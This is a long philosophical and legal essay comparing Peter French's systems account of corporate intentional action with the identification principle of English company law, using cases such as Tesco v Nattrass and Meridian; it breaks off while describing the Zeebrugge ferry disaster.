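# French's Systems Principle and the Identification Principle: Corporate Intentional Action and Its Application to AI Systems

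## What it means to call a corporate act intentional

People say that a company polluted a river, deceived its customers or bribed an official, and that it meant to. Philosophers and lawyers have long disagreed about whether such statements can be literally true, given that a company has no body or brain apart from those of the people in it. Those who defend them usually rely on one of two principles. The systems principle comes from the American philosopher Peter French, who argued in 1979 that a company acts, and intends what it does, through its internal decision structure: its chart of who decides what and its rules for what counts as a company decision. The identification principle comes from English company law, where judges pick out a senior person and treat that person's acts and state of mind as the company's own. Some writers on artificial intelligence have since used corporate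 responsibility as a model to argue that a robot, too, could be responsible for what it does and liable to punishment. Bhargava and Velasquez (2019), in *Is Corporate Responsibility Relevant to Artificial Intelligence Responsibility?*, collect passages from Lawrence Solum, Gabriel Hallevy, Peter Asaro and others who make this argument.

Three employees of subsidiaries of a French-American telecommunications equipment group bribed foreign public officials. The group's holding company took no direct part, but in June 2021 the Court of Cassation, France's highest court for civil and criminal cases, held it criminally liable. According to a summary by the legal publisher Chambers, the court did so because the three had acted on behalf of a group policy that the holding company had established.

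Suppose someone says that a company bribed officials on purpose. This could be shorthand for what several people did, some by paying the bribes and others by writing the policy. It is literally true only if the bribery was the company's act as well as the employees', and the company intended it. People who say such things are normally complaining, so we can also ask whether the company is morally responsible, meaning that it is a fitting target for the complaint. The bribery could be the company's act without the company having intended it, and the company could have intended it without being morally responsible.

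### Intentional under a description

French took his account of action from the philosopher Donald Davidson. In *Agency*, Davidson (1971) asks what separates the things a person does from the things that merely happen to him. His main example is a man who spills his coffee. The man may spill it because he wants to, because he wants to empty his cup and wrongly thinks it contains tea, or because somebody jiggles his hand. When he mistakes the coffee for tea, he does not spill the coffee intentionally, but spilling it is still something he does, unlike when somebody jiggles his hand. Davidson argues that this is because the mistaken man intentionally empties the cup, and his emptying the cup and his spilling the coffee are a single event under two descriptions. He concludes that a person is the agent of an event if and only if there is some description of what he did under which he did it intentionally.

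The same reasoning explains why Davidson thinks it a mistake to speak of a class of intentional actions. Hamlet intentionally kills the man behind the arras (a wall hanging), but he does not intentionally kill Polonius. The man behind the arras is Polonius, so there was only one killing. If being intentional were a property of events themselves, this killing would both have it and lack it. An event is therefore intentional only under certain descriptions. Agency does not depend on the description, so if the killing is Hamlet's act at all, it is his act however anyone describes it. Many philosophers accept at least the general connection between action and intention, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on action.

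Whether a company did something on purpose depends on how the act is described. A firm might adopt a cheaper way of disposing of its waste and thereby poison a river. The firm intended to dispose of the waste cheaply, and doing so was the same event as poisoning the river. So if firms act at all, this one poisoned the river, but it does not follow that it did so on purpose.

French also needs Davidson because a company acts only when somebody in it does something, so there is no corporate event separate from what employees do. In his essay *Corporate Moral Agency*, French argues that a single event can have two descriptions that are not equivalent, "Executive X's doing y" and "Corporation C's doing z". For example, the same event can be described as the directors raising their hands and as the company making a decision. If the corporate description is true, and the event is intentional under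 it, the company satisfies Davidson's criterion. French also kept Davidson's account of what an intention consists of. As Fourie (2026) recounts in *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems*, Davidson takes an agent's reason for acting to be a favourable attitude paired with a belief, which together cause the action and make sense of it; French accordingly wrote of "a corporate desire coupled with a corporate belief".

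But in Davidson's examples, redescribing the deed doesn't change the agent. The man who emptied the cup is the man who spilled the coffee. French changes the agent along with the description, and nothing in the criterion permits this, since it concerns what a person did and whether that same person did it intentionally.

What Joel Feinberg called the accordion effect may not close the gap. When a man moves his finger, flicks a switch, lights a room and alerts a prowler, we can truly say that he did each of these things, because an agent causes what his actions cause. There are two difficulties with extending a company's deeds in the same way, from the policy at the top to the bribe at the bottom. First, everything a company does passes through other agents, and a footnote of Davidson's gives a reason to doubt that the effect carries through them. If Jones intentionally causes Smith to shoot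 Clifford, and Smith too acts intentionally, nobody will conclude that Jones shot Clifford, and people may differ over whether Jones killed him. Second, Davidson holds that a person's deeds all go back to primitive actions, which he takes to be bodily movements (in a generous sense of "movement" that has to cover deciding and computing), and a company has no body to move.

Davidson supplies the form of French's claim but not the grounds for it, so French needs a rule for when an employee's act is also the company's. He says the company's decision structure provides that rule.

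Ouyang and Shiner (1995), in *Organizations and Agency*, call Davidson's notion of agency weak, meaning that it admits many more cases than the standard one in which a person does exactly what he set out to do. They think this weakness protects French from critics who object that companies lack human intentions. On their reading, French needs only a true sentence that says the company did something intentionally, and the company's policies and procedures could make that sentence true. This argument seems a little hasty, because a sentence that ascribes an intention to a company is true only if the company has that intention, or something that deserves the name. The critics' question therefore still has to be answered before French's criterion can be met. Davidson remarked that to explain agency by way of intention is to explain the obscure by the more obscure.

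### Being the cause and having to answer

French distinguishes two senses of "responsible". In what he calls the "who-dun-it" sense, a burst pipe can be responsible for a flood. The other sense is accountability, or "having a liability to answer". A tenant can hold the landlord, but not the pipe, accountable for the flood. Accountability depends on an existing relationship between the one who answers and the one who may demand the answer. French says such relationships can be created by contracts, promises, hirings, and entry into John Rawls's "original position", an imaginary meeting at which people choose the principles of their society.

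French's *The Corporation as a Moral Person* (1979), quoted in Hasnas's *Reflections on Corporate Moral Responsibility and the Problem Solving Technique of Alexander the Great* (2012), sets two conditions for accountability. The subject must have caused the event, and either the subject intended the action in question or the event was "the direct result of an intentional act of the subject". The second alternative matters in practice because few companies set out to do harm. The firm with the cheap waste disposal can be accountable for poisoning the river even if it did not intend to, as long as the poisoning resulted directly from something it did intentionally.

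Calling a corporate act intentional is different from holding the corporation legally liable for it. Fourie starts from Kant's distinction between legality, which concerns the outward form of dealings between agents, and morality, which concerns their inner motives. Fourie adds that a legal system can use legal personhood to give rights and duties to more or less anything. The law can therefore hold parties liable for acts they did not commit. Under vicarious liability, for example, parents sometimes have to pay for what their young children do. Since a ruling of November 2020, the Court of Cassation has also allowed a company's criminal liability to pass, under certain conditions, to another company that absorbs it in a merger. The absorbing company may have had no part in the offence, so holding it liable does not establish who committed the offence.

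Bhargava and Velasquez argue that the legal personhood of companies may be a precedent for treating other non-human things as legal persons, but does not show whether any of them has the capacities that moral responsibility requires. They also distinguish *being* responsible from being *held* responsible, which adds a hostile response to the judgement, such as resentment, shunning, a fine or prison. There might be excellent reasons to fine a company even if it was never to blame, such as getting its shareholders to watch the board more closely. Moral beliefs do influence the law, however. Velasquez had argued in 2003 that corporate liability law derives in part from what people already believe about moral responsibility, so a mistake about the moral question is likely to end up in the statutes.

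### Individualism and collectivism

Individualists hold that only human beings act, intend and deserve blame. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collective Responsibility* (2005) traces the position to Max Weber, who argued in 1914 that groups cannot think or form intentions, and that nobody can distinguish a genuinely collective action from many people acting alike. In 1948 H. D. Lewis added the moral objection that people are guilty only in relation to conduct they themselves thought wrong, and he called collective responsibility "barbarous". R. S. Downie argued that blame requires a morally faulty decision, which only individuals can make. Individualists can still talk about what companies do. Jan Narveson says only that nothing except an individual can *literally* bear full responsibility, which leaves room to treat such talk as metaphor or abbreviation. On this view, one can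 say "the company bribed the officials on purpose" as long as one can restate it in terms of the three employees and the people who made the policy.

Collectivists deny that blame for what a group does always falls on its members individually. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collective Moral Responsibility* explains, French contrasts an aggregate, such as the crowd at a road accident, with a conglomerate, such as a university or a large firm, which has decision procedures and remains the same body when its members change. Blame for what an aggregate does falls on each of its members, but blame for what a conglomerate does need not. Ludwig (2019), in *From Individual to Collective Responsibility*, calls the collectivist claim the autonomy thesis, which holds that a group may be morally responsible for a harm even if its members are not, or not in the same way or to the same degree.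 French's evidence includes predicates that are never true of a single person, such as "disbanded" or "passed an amendment". These are good evidence that some acts belong to groups, but poor evidence that groups have intentions or deserve blame, since a crowd can disband without intending to and without anyone being to blame. David Cooper relied instead on the fact that people blame clubs and nations as well as individuals, but he conceded that this habit might be misguided.

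### The two principles

With C for a company, A for an act and P for a person, the principles come to this:

- Systems principle: if C's internal decision structure produced A and recognised A as C's, then A is C's own intentional act.
- Identification principle: if P is C's directing mind and will, then what P does and thinks in that capacity, C does and thinks.

"Systems principle" is a convenient label for French's view. His own term is "Corporate Internal Decision structure", or CID structure, and the fourth chapter of his 1984 book is titled "Corporate Internal Decision Structures". The legal scholar Elise Bant uses a similar phrase, "systems intentionality", for her own model, in which a company's systems, policies and practices manifest its state of mind. "Identification principle" is the lawyers' term, and they call the senior person the "directing mind and will". In *Catching the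 Corporate Conscience*, Bant calls the principle the "Identification Theory" and classes it among individualistic approaches. That seems right, because every mind the principle involves is human, so an individualist can accept it as a legal convention. French's principle, however, is of no use to anyone who thinks that companies cannot have intentions.

The principles also differ in how they attribute the act to the company. French's schema attributes act and intention together, from the same structure. The identification principle attributes both only when the senior person did the deed. If a director knew about the bribes and three employees of a subsidiary paid them, the principle attributes the director's knowledge to the company, but something else must connect the company to the payments. Diamantis (2020), in *The Body Corporate*, observes that scholars have given the corporate mind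 ample attention, but that the law also needs an account of the corporate body to determine which effects in the world are corporate acts. In the telecommunications case, the court's appeal to group policy looks much more like French's approach. Under the identification principle, the holding company would have escaped liability unless one of the three employees, or someone above them who shared their guilty state of mind, had been senior enough to count as the company.

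Neither schema includes moral responsibility. French adds a premise to reach it, and Ouyang and Shiner, who reconstruct his argument step by step, find that he states this premise in two strengths. For most of the 1979 article, being an agent in Davidson's sense is necessary for being a "moral person", French's term for a subject that can bear moral responsibility. By the end, it is both necessary and sufficient. His argument needs the stronger version, because if agency is only necessary, a company could be an agent without being a moral person, just as a lawyer need not be a judge even if every judge is a lawyer.

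## The systems principle: French's internal decision structure

French opens *The Corporation as a Moral Person* with a dispute in the *New York Times*. Gulf Oil had run an advertisement that blamed the energy crisis on every part of society, and the columnist Tom Wicker replied by blaming Gulf for the crisis and for nearly every other social ill. French asks what it means to hold a company morally responsible, not whether Wicker was right. He concludes that companies are "full-fledged moral persons", with whatever privileges, rights and duties such persons normally have, which is a much stronger claim than Wicker needed.

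French's argument does not rely on the fact that companies are already persons in law. Axeman (1990) explains in *The Duo-Dimensionality of Corporate Responsibility* that French separates the metaphysical, moral and legal notions of a person and sets the legal one aside. French uses "metaphysical person" to mean an intentional agent.

### The argument in steps

Set out as premises, the 1979 argument looks like this:

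1. A subject is accountable for what it does intentionally and for what directly results.
2. A subject is the agent of an event if the event is intentional under some true description of what that subject did.
3. One event can be an executive's act under one description and the company's act under another.
4. Every company has an internal decision structure, made up of a chart of roles and a set of recognition rules.
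5. When people fill their roles and follow the rules, it is true to say that the company did something.
6. When what they do also carries out established company policy, the company did it for its own reasons, and so intentionally.
7. The company's reasons may differ from those of everybody who took part, so statements about its intentions do not translate into statements about theirs.
8. Therefore a company is an intentional agent in its own right.
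9. Every intentional agent is a moral person.
10. Therefore a company is a moral person, and it is accountable in the way step 1 describes.

Davidson's criterion does not justify changing the agent along with the description, so French tries to justify that change in steps 4 and 5. Step 7 is just as important, because without it an individualist could accept everything up to step 6 and still treat the company's reasons as a summary of the executives' reasons. In a Japanese study of the debate over *Corporate Moral Agency*, Goto reports John Danley's objection to step 9, which is that French declares every intentional agent a moral person without first explaining what a moral person is.

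### Roles and rules

The organisational chart identifies what French calls the "players", ranks them and shows who answers to whom. The recognition rules determine which of the players' actions count as company decisions. French borrows the idea from the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, who used it for the rules officials use to identify what is law. Some of French's recognition rules are procedural. For example, a department may have to reach a decision collectively, then have it approved at a higher level and again at the highest.

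French calls the chart the "grammar" of corporate decision-making and the recognition rules its "logic". Goto finds this a little hard to follow and explains it with baseball, where knowing that a team has a pitcher and a catcher is different from knowing what counts as a run. Lecture slides on French's *Corporate Moral Agency* use chess instead, with the pieces as the grammar and the moves each piece may make as the logic. Similarly, a chart may show that a company has a treasurer and a board without showing which of them must approve a loan before the company has agreed to borrow.

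French's other kind of recognition rule concerns policy. He thinks that a company recognises a decision as its own by the policy the decision carries out as well as by the procedure that led to it. Chess has no equivalent, because a legal move still counts as a move even if it wrecks the player's strategy. French says that every company has a general policy or "basic belief", a phrase he takes from G. C. Buzby of the Chilton Company, and he warns readers not to confuse it with the company's public image. According to Goto, French finds this policy in places such as the articles of incorporation, the mission statement and top management's message in the annual report. The annual report seems an odd source for a policy that is supposed to be distinct from the company's public image.

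When the chart and the rules work together, they produce what French calls a "subordination and synthesis" of individuals' acts and intentions. People's private aims give way to the requirements of their roles, and their separate contributions combine into one decision. French says that the structure "incorporates" the acts of biological persons, by which he means, fairly literally, that it takes those acts into the company.

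### Gulf Oil and the uranium cartel

French's example is a decision by Gulf Oil to join a uranium cartel. The executives in the example are imaginary, but the cartel was real. NZPA-Reuter's *Top U.S. court refuses to halt anti-trust suit*, from 1981, describes a group of uranium producers that controlled prices and supply between 1972 and 1975, and names Gulf Oil and Gulf Minerals (Canada) among the defendants in a suit over the cartel.

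Three of them, X, Y and Z, have to decide whether Gulf will join. They work from a pile of reports from people lower down in the company. Those people may have had personal reasons for writing what they did, but their colleagues' contributions have diluted these reasons by the time the reports reach the top. X, Y and Z then vote. Gulf's procedures authorise them to settle the question this way, so their vote is also Gulf's decision.

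French allows that the three may have voted for different reasons, including a bribe. Suppose that X took a bribe, Y thought the cartel would be good for Gulf, and Z sided with Y because he wanted Y's support for a promotion. Only Y was thinking about the company's interests. But joining the cartel fits Gulf's established policy of increasing its profits, so French concludes that Gulf joined because it wanted higher profits and believed that joining would bring them. On his account, this would still be true if all three executives had been bribed and none had thought about profits.

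Goto breaks the relation between the executives' act and the company's act into separate claims. Neither act causes the other, because there is only one event. The two acts also can't diverge, so if all three executives vote to join, Gulf cannot have decided to stay out. But they have different "causal ancestors", French's term for the reasons behind them.

The last claim is hard to reconcile with the rest. For Davidson, an agent's reason is a cause of the action, and an event has the same causes however we describe it. If the executives' voting simply is Gulf's deciding, the bribe helped to cause Gulf's decision, and Gulf's desire for profit must have helped to cause the vote. Where all three executives took bribes, it isn't obvious how the desire for profit did so. French could reply that the profit policy shaped the reports and put the cartel on the agenda. That may well be true of most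 company decisions. But his test requires only that the decision be "consistent with" the implementation of company policy, and a decision can be consistent with a policy by luck. To derive a corporate reason from the structure, he needs the policy to have made some difference to what the executives did.

A decision can also fit more than one policy. Gulf and Gulf Minerals argued that American courts could not examine the cartel, because the governments of Canada, France, South Africa and Australia had "mandated" the cartel's actions. If so, perhaps Gulf joined to comply with those governments and would have joined even at a loss. Presumably Gulf had policies of obeying governments and of making money, and joining the cartel was consistent with both. We cannot tell from French's test which policy was Gulf's reason for joining, although the answer could greatly affect how much we blame the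 company.

### When the redescription fails

In his 1984 book *Collective and Corporate Responsibility*, French calls the decision structure a "redescription license", as Raymond Pfeiffer, in *The Central Distinction in the Theory of Corporate Moral Personhood*, recounts. The licence has conditions. If a clerk in the post room signs the cartel agreement in Gulf's name, he does not hold a role that can commit Gulf to it. If X, Y and Z agree to join over dinner, when the rules require a recorded vote and the board's approval, they have the right roles but have not followed the procedure. In both cases people did something and Gulf did not. (Strictly, this requires French to hold that an act is the company's *only* when the structure recognises it. The wording of his formula is that it is proper to call an act intentional *when* it carries out policy, but the recognition rules would be pointless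 if they never excluded anything.)

Suppose the three executives follow the correct procedure and vote to give Gulf's uranium mines to a friend of X's, against every policy Gulf has. French's view seems to be that this is not a corporate decision in the full sense, because a corporate decision must also fit the company's policies. But companies sometimes change their policies, and a vote to abolish a policy does not carry out that policy. French could say that such a vote carries out some more general policy, such as the purposes laid down in the company's charter, but this leaves open where the charter came from. Goto asks who forms the company's intentions in the first place, and how, and does not find an answer in French's work.

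The condition about policy also threatens to let companies off too easily. A firm might forbid bribery in its handbook but promote the salespeople who bribe. If its policy is only what the handbook contains, the bribes are never the firm's own acts, and any firm can avoid blame with a well-drafted handbook. French's warning about the public image suggests that he would consider more than the handbook. Pfeiffer's description of the decision structure also includes customs as well as rules, procedures and roles. This is surely the better reading, but it makes the structure harder to identify. Firms don't write down a custom of bribery, so an outsider has to judge whether the firm has one or merely has many dishonest employees. French later proposed a separate principle, "responsive adjustment", for some of the harm that a company did not originally intend.

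Another objection is that the company grants itself this licence. Goto points out that a firm's customers and suppliers have little reason to care how it distributes authority internally. They need to know whether society, chiefly through company law, treats the firm as something that can have rights and duties. The philosopher Manuel Velasquez, one of French's main critics, agreed in 1983 that some corporate acts do not reduce to the acts of members, but he explained them by "constitutive rules", which make what members do count as what the company does. So a critic of French can accept step 5 and object only at step 6.

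The two explanations are partly compatible. The law may determine that a company called Gulf exists, and Gulf's own structure may determine what it decided. But they give different answers when an employee exceeds his authority. The law often holds a company to a contract that the employee had no internal permission to sign, as long as he appeared to have it. French can say that the company is then liable for an act that was not its own. This position is coherent and fits his decision to leave legal personhood out of the argument.

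### Crowds and organised bodies

Only groups with a decision structure can satisfy the systems principle, and in the 1984 book French tried to identify these groups. He distinguishes aggregates from conglomerates by membership alone, since any change of members turns an aggregate into a different group. Students waiting at a bus stop are an aggregate, and French thinks mobs, teenage gangs and a person's neighbours are too, whereas General Motors and the United States Congress are conglomerates. Axeman also describes a type that French calls a statistical collectivity. Someone who says that the American people have the highest standard of living in the world is talking about most Americans, and French treats "the American people" here as an aggregate in disguise.

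French claims that all conglomerates have three features that aggregates lack. They have an internal organisation with procedures for making decisions. They enforce standards of conduct on their members that are stricter than those that apply outside the group. They also have defined roles that give some members power over others.

In Axeman's account, if we blame a mob for wrecking a shop, we establish only that the mob caused the damage, and each member shares in that causal responsibility. Whether a member is morally responsible depends on whether he has an excuse, for example that the crowd swept him along against his will. But if Gulf is to blame for joining the cartel, we would still have to look separately at what X did and why to decide whether he is to blame too.

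Pfeiffer argued in 1990 that French's distinction is at best one of degree. He uses one of French's own examples of an aggregate, the neighbours of Kitty Genovese. On the account then current, they watched passively while a man murdered her. Pfeiffer imagines that a woman on the second floor saw that a man on the third was calm and therefore did nothing, which would be a rudimentary decision procedure. The apartment manager, who could decide which tenants lost their leases, might have enforced standards of conduct without saying a word. A lawyer in the building who had once called a meeting about the landlord would have had a role with some power. If so, the neighbours had all three features, though more weakly than a company has them.

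Pfeiffer invented these details, and they show less than he thinks. The neighbours may have influenced one another, but nothing in his story determines when the *group* has decided something. If the woman had shouted for help and the man had stayed silent, there would be no fact about what the neighbours had decided as a group. They had no recognition rule. French's 1979 account requires one, though his three features of 1984 leave it somewhat vague. Still, Pfeiffer is right that real groups fall along a scale. Tenants who meet twice and agree to decide things by a show of hands have a recognition rule of sorts, and it would be strange to say that a moral person came into existence at the second meeting.

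Pfeiffer also attacks the membership test. He imagines people who retired from Gulf ten years ago and now say that it "just isn't the same company". Little has changed except the personnel, but a court has since convicted Gulf of some repugnant practice that began after they left. If the retirees are right, a change of members has changed the company's identity, and Gulf may be an aggregate after all. French treats "Gulf Oil" as a name that refers to the same thing in all circumstances, but Pfeiffer says that this assumes what French has to prove. French also can't answer that Gulf's policies and procedures have stayed the same, because he would then be using them to decide what membership was meant to decide. Pfeiffer concludes that whether Gulf is the same company depends on our purposes. Retirees will say that it is or isn't still their company depending on whether they are proud or ashamed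 of its recent record.

This argument is less persuasive. The same retirees presumably expect Gulf to keep paying their pensions, which suggests they think Gulf has changed, as a person might, rather than been replaced by another company. Pfeiffer would reply that paying debts is just another purpose for which we choose to call it the same company. But French defines an aggregate as a group that becomes a different group with *any* change of membership, and nobody thinks Gulf became a new company each time a clerk retired. At most, the retirees' example could show that a company might not survive a very large turnover.

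Pfeiffer's simpler and more damaging objection is that the membership test establishes only whether a group can outlast its members, whereas moral personhood, for French, depends on having a decision structure. A group might have one without the other. Pfeiffer describes a company in anarchy, where demoralised staff ignore the procedures and policies. It is still a company and can still outlast its members, but it has no working decision structure, so French has no basis for calling it a moral person while the chaos lasts. Pfeiffer compares this to the distinction between cats and humans. Biology can tell them apart, but showing that all and only humans are persons takes a further argument.

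French could give up the membership test and ask directly whether a group has a decision structure. The systems principle would survive, since it does not mention aggregates or conglomerates. Pfeiffer leaves room for this by allowing that French's three features might be criteria of moral personhood, as long as we accept that groups have them, and are therefore responsible, to different degrees. That is a retreat from "full-fledged" moral persons, and it has the awkward consequence that a company could reduce its responsibility by letting its procedures deteriorate.

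### From persons to actors, and from desires to plans

French made two changes of his own in the mid-1990s, which Goto traces through a 1995 book and a 1996 article. He began calling companies moral "actors" instead of moral persons, because the word "person" had caused more confusion than clarity. He now said that resemblance to a human being is irrelevant to whether something qualifies as an actor. He still held that an actor with intentions can be morally responsible. But the 1979 paper had derived companies' rights and privileges from their status as moral persons, and it is much less clear that a mere actor has any.

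French also changed his account of intention. He came to think that Davidson's model, which he had used in 1979, undermined his conclusion. If every intention consists of a desire and a belief, and only human beings have those, then a company's intention is either a metaphor or the intention of some human being, and step 7 fails. So he gave up the model and turned to the American philosopher Michael Bratman, who explains intentions by their role in plans. People make plans, stick to them, fit them together, fill in the details and sometimes reconsider them. A plan commits a person to doing something later, and French thought that making such commitments was the core of intending.

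This suits companies rather well. If Gulf plans to sell uranium at the cartel's price for the next five years, the plan rules out a cheap sale to an old customer and requires Gulf to decide who will attend the cartel's meetings. It will still be Gulf's plan after X, Y and Z retire. French could now say that the decision structure is how a company forms its plans and keeps to them. The three bribed executives are also less of a problem, because their vote committed Gulf to a course of action whatever they had in mind, and French no longer needs to find a corporate desire behind the vote.

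The condition for a corporate intentional act also looks simpler in the 1995 book. French says that when an employee's act implements company policy, we can properly describe it as done to advance the company's plans, and so as an intentional act of the company. This covers the three employees in the telecommunications case better than the Gulf example does, because a group policy connected their bribes to the holding company and the argument does not require a board vote on the bribes. It also makes identifying the policy correctly even more important.

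According to Goto, French's critics mostly ignored these changes, and Velasquez went on criticising the earlier view. *The Contours of Corporate Moral Agency* (Strudler 2023) does consider arguments from both French and Bratman, but rejects them. Goto objects that Bratman never meant plans to replace desires and beliefs. In Bratman's theory, a plan sets problems and rules out options that do not fit it, and the agent then weighs the remaining options against his desires and beliefs. Gulf's plan to honour the cartel might rule out a cheap sale, but it would not determine whether Gulf opens a new mine in Canada or in Australia. Choosing between them requires wanting one more than the other, so if French is to attribute the choice to Gulf rather than to its executives, he still needs something in the company that functions as a desire.

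## The identification principle: treating a senior person's mind as the company's

The identification principle does not have to find a desire in the company itself, because it takes a human being's desires, beliefs and knowledge and treats them as the company's. The British government's *Factsheet* (2023) on the principle describes it as the test of whether a natural person's actions and mind can count as those of a legal person. A court that applies it has to do the following:

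1. Find the person who was the company's directing mind and will for the activity in question.
2. Establish what that person did, and what he knew or intended.
3. Treat both as the company's own.

Most of the legal argument concerns step 1. The Crown Prosecution Service's *Corporate Prosecutions* tells prosecutors in England and Wales to look at the company's constitution, its governance and the board's delegation of authority. They may not assume that a director is the directing mind for every purpose, so a finance director might be the company's mind when it borrows money but not when it orders a ship. French would use much the same documents to work out a company's decision structure, but the prosecutor uses them only to find the right person, and then only that person's mind matters.

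Step 2 requires the same evidence as a case against the person alone. The person must also have acted in his role, so a company is not guilty of robbery if its managing director robs a bank at the weekend. Step 3 requires no evidence, because it is a rule of law.

### Answering for somebody else's wrong

Under vicarious liability, a company is liable for someone else's wrong. If a delivery driver carelessly knocks down a cyclist, the cyclist can sue the driver's employer without showing that anyone in management was careless. The identification principle instead makes the company liable for its own wrong, by treating a senior person's wrong as the company's. The judge Lord Reid described such a person as acting "as the company" and not for it.

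This difference matters most in criminal law. The Crown Prosecution Service says that vicarious liability applies mainly to strict liability offences, such as some road traffic offences, which require no proof of a guilty state of mind. Fraud requires dishonesty, so a prosecutor who charges a company with fraud normally has to show that someone who counts as the company was dishonest, unless a statute provides another way. American law is less demanding. Slaughter and May's *The Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) explains that a company there can be guilty of its employees' crimes if they meant to benefit it.

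Parliament has also created offences of failing to prevent bribery, the facilitation of tax evasion and, since September 2025, fraud. The fraud offence applies only to large organisations. A company commits one of these offences when somebody who works for it commits the underlying crime, unless it had adequate or reasonable procedures to prevent that crime. The company is guilty of failing to prevent the crime, not of the crime itself.

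### A burnt cargo and a packet of washing powder

The phrase "directing mind and will" comes from a civil case, *Lennard's Carrying Co v Asiatic Petroleum* (1915). A ship with defective boilers ran aground, its cargo of benzine caught fire, and the cargo's owners sued the company that owned the ship. An 1894 statute excused a shipowner from liability for a fire that happened without his "actual fault or privity", meaning that he was neither personally at fault nor knowingly involved. Vicarious liability could not settle the case because this defence depended on the owner's own fault, and the owner was a company.

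Viscount Haldane, the Lord Chancellor, said that a corporation is an abstraction with no mind or body of its own, so a court must look for its will in a person. Here that person was Mr Lennard, a director who took an active part in managing the ship. The company had to prove that the fire happened without his fault, but it failed. An individualist would agree with Haldane's premise that companies do not have minds.

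The criminal courts adopted the idea in three cases in 1944. In one, *Moore v Bresler*, two officials had defrauded their own company by selling its goods and had made false tax returns in its name. The High Court held that the company was guilty of making the returns. In a civil case in 1957, Lord Denning compared a company to a human body, in which the directors and managers are the brain and other employees are merely hands.

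*Tesco Supermarkets v Nattrass* (1971) is still the leading case. A poster in the window of a Tesco shop in Northwich advertised washing powder at a shilling off the usual price. When the cheap packets ran out, an assistant filled the shelf with ordinary ones without telling the shop manager, Mr Clement, who didn't notice. The shop then charged a customer the full price for one. The Trade Descriptions Act 1968 made it an offence to indicate that goods were on sale for less than the seller was charging, whatever the seller intended. But the seller had a defence if the offence was due to "another person" and the seller had taken all reasonable precautions.

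The House of Lords, then the country's highest court, quashed Tesco's conviction. It held that Mr Clement was too junior to count as the company, so he was "another person" even though he ran its shop. Only the precautions taken by the people at the top mattered, and they had set up a proper system of supervision. Lord Reid held that the board, the managing director and perhaps other superior officers could count as the company, as could anyone to whom the board had delegated part of its functions with full discretion.

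The words "full discretion" have made the test very hard to meet. In *Serious Fraud Office v Barclays* (2018), prosecutors alleged that the bank and executives including its former chief executive had dishonestly concealed fees the bank paid to Qatari investors during the financial crisis. A judge refused to reinstate the charges against the bank because the board had kept control of the fundraising and the executives could not act independently of it. The executives who stood trial were all later acquitted. It may be difficult to find anyone who is a company's directing mind for a deal of that size if its chief executive is not.

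### Rigged bids and a secret purchase

The Supreme Court of Canada was more generous to prosecutors in *Canadian Dredge and Dock Co v The Queen* (1985). A group of dredging companies had rigged their bids for public contracts, and each company had a manager who ran its bidding. Four of the companies appealed against their convictions, partly on the ground that the managers had acted for their own benefit and against instructions. The court upheld the convictions. It said that a company could have several directing minds, each with authority over a different field, and that forbidding the crime did not excuse the company. It attributed a manager's crime to the company on three conditions:

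- The manager acted within the field that the company had given him.
- He was not acting totally in fraud of the company.
- The crime was at least partly for the company's benefit, by design or by result.

It seems fair not to treat a manager's mind as the company's while he is defrauding it, but this exception is hard to square with the theory behind the principle. If the manager is the company when he acts, the company cannot also be his victim. To state the exception, the court had to distinguish what the manager wanted from what was good for the company, so it must already have had some idea of the company's interests that did not come from the manager's mind.

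*Meridian Global Funds Management Asia v Securities Commission* (1995) was an appeal from New Zealand to the Privy Council in London. Meridian's chief investment officer, Koo, and a colleague had used funds under its management to buy a large holding in a New Zealand company without the board's knowledge. New Zealand law required anyone with a substantial holding in a listed company to disclose it as soon as they knew of it. The Privy Council had to decide whether Koo's knowledge counted as Meridian's.

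Lord Hoffmann held that Koo's knowledge counted as Meridian's. He asked whose knowledge was meant to count as the company's under this particular statute, so Koo did not have to be Meridian's directing mind and will in any general sense. The statute existed to tell the market quickly who was buying shares, so he chose the person with authority to buy them. Otherwise a company could avoid disclosure by having a board that paid little attention. He interpreted *Lennard's* and *Tesco* as answers to the same question about other statutes.

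Lord Hoffmann added that there is no such thing as "the company as such", only the rules that make certain people's acts count as a company's. These rules serve the same purpose as French's recognition rules, but they belong to the law rather than the company, so they are closer to the constitutive rules that Velasquez proposed. If he is right, courts choose which person's mind to treat as the company's rather than finding a mind of the company's own, and their choice can change from one statute to the next.

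### Tesco under both principles

Under the identification principle, Tesco is not guilty because the assistant and Mr Clement did not count as the company, and the people who did had been careful. Under the systems principle, Tesco itself intentionally sold the packet, because selling washing powder at the till was part of the shop staff's role, they followed Tesco's procedures for selling it, and selling it carried out Tesco's policy.

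Tesco did not intentionally charge more than the poster promised. Its policy was to honour special offers, and it had a system of supervision to make sure that its shops did. Both principles therefore clear Tesco of deliberate overcharging, but they differ on whether the mistake in the shop was Tesco's. The House of Lords held that it was another person's. French can say that Tesco itself made the mistake, just as the man in Davidson's example spills his coffee by mistake. Tesco might even be accountable for the overcharge, if it resulted directly from something Tesco did intentionally, namely selling whatever was on the shelf at the usual price.

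The verdicts differ much more if we change the facts. Suppose Tesco pays its managers bonuses for bringing in customers and never penalises them for leaving old posters up. Supervisors come to expect the posters to stay, new managers learn the practice from old ones, and no director hears of it. Under the identification principle, Tesco has still not deliberately deceived anybody, because nobody at the top knew. On the better reading of French, which counts customs as part of the decision structure, the deception carries out an established policy, so Tesco deliberately deceived its customers.

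Now suppose the directors run an honest system, but the managing director has a grudge against the people of Northwich. He rings Mr Clement, tells him to keep the poster up and the price high, and asks him not to tell anyone else at Tesco. The managing director is clearly a directing mind, and he is using his authority over the shops, so the identification principle makes his deception Tesco's. French would probably call it the managing director's own act, because the order went against policy and bypassed every procedure that could have made it a corporate decision. Most customers would presumably agree with French about the bonuses, but they might be less sure about the grudge, since a company that gives one man the power to do this has perhaps exposed them to a risk.

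### Large firms and small ones

In March 1987 the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* left the Belgian port of Zeebrugge with its bow doors open. It capsized within minutes, and 193 people died. The assistant bosun, whose job was to close the doors, was asleep in his cabin. The chief officer, who should have made sure they were shut, had left the car deck. The captain could not see the doors from the bridge and, following normal practice, assumed they were closed because nobody had told him otherwise. Some of the company's captains had asked for warning lights on the bridge, but managers on shore had refused.

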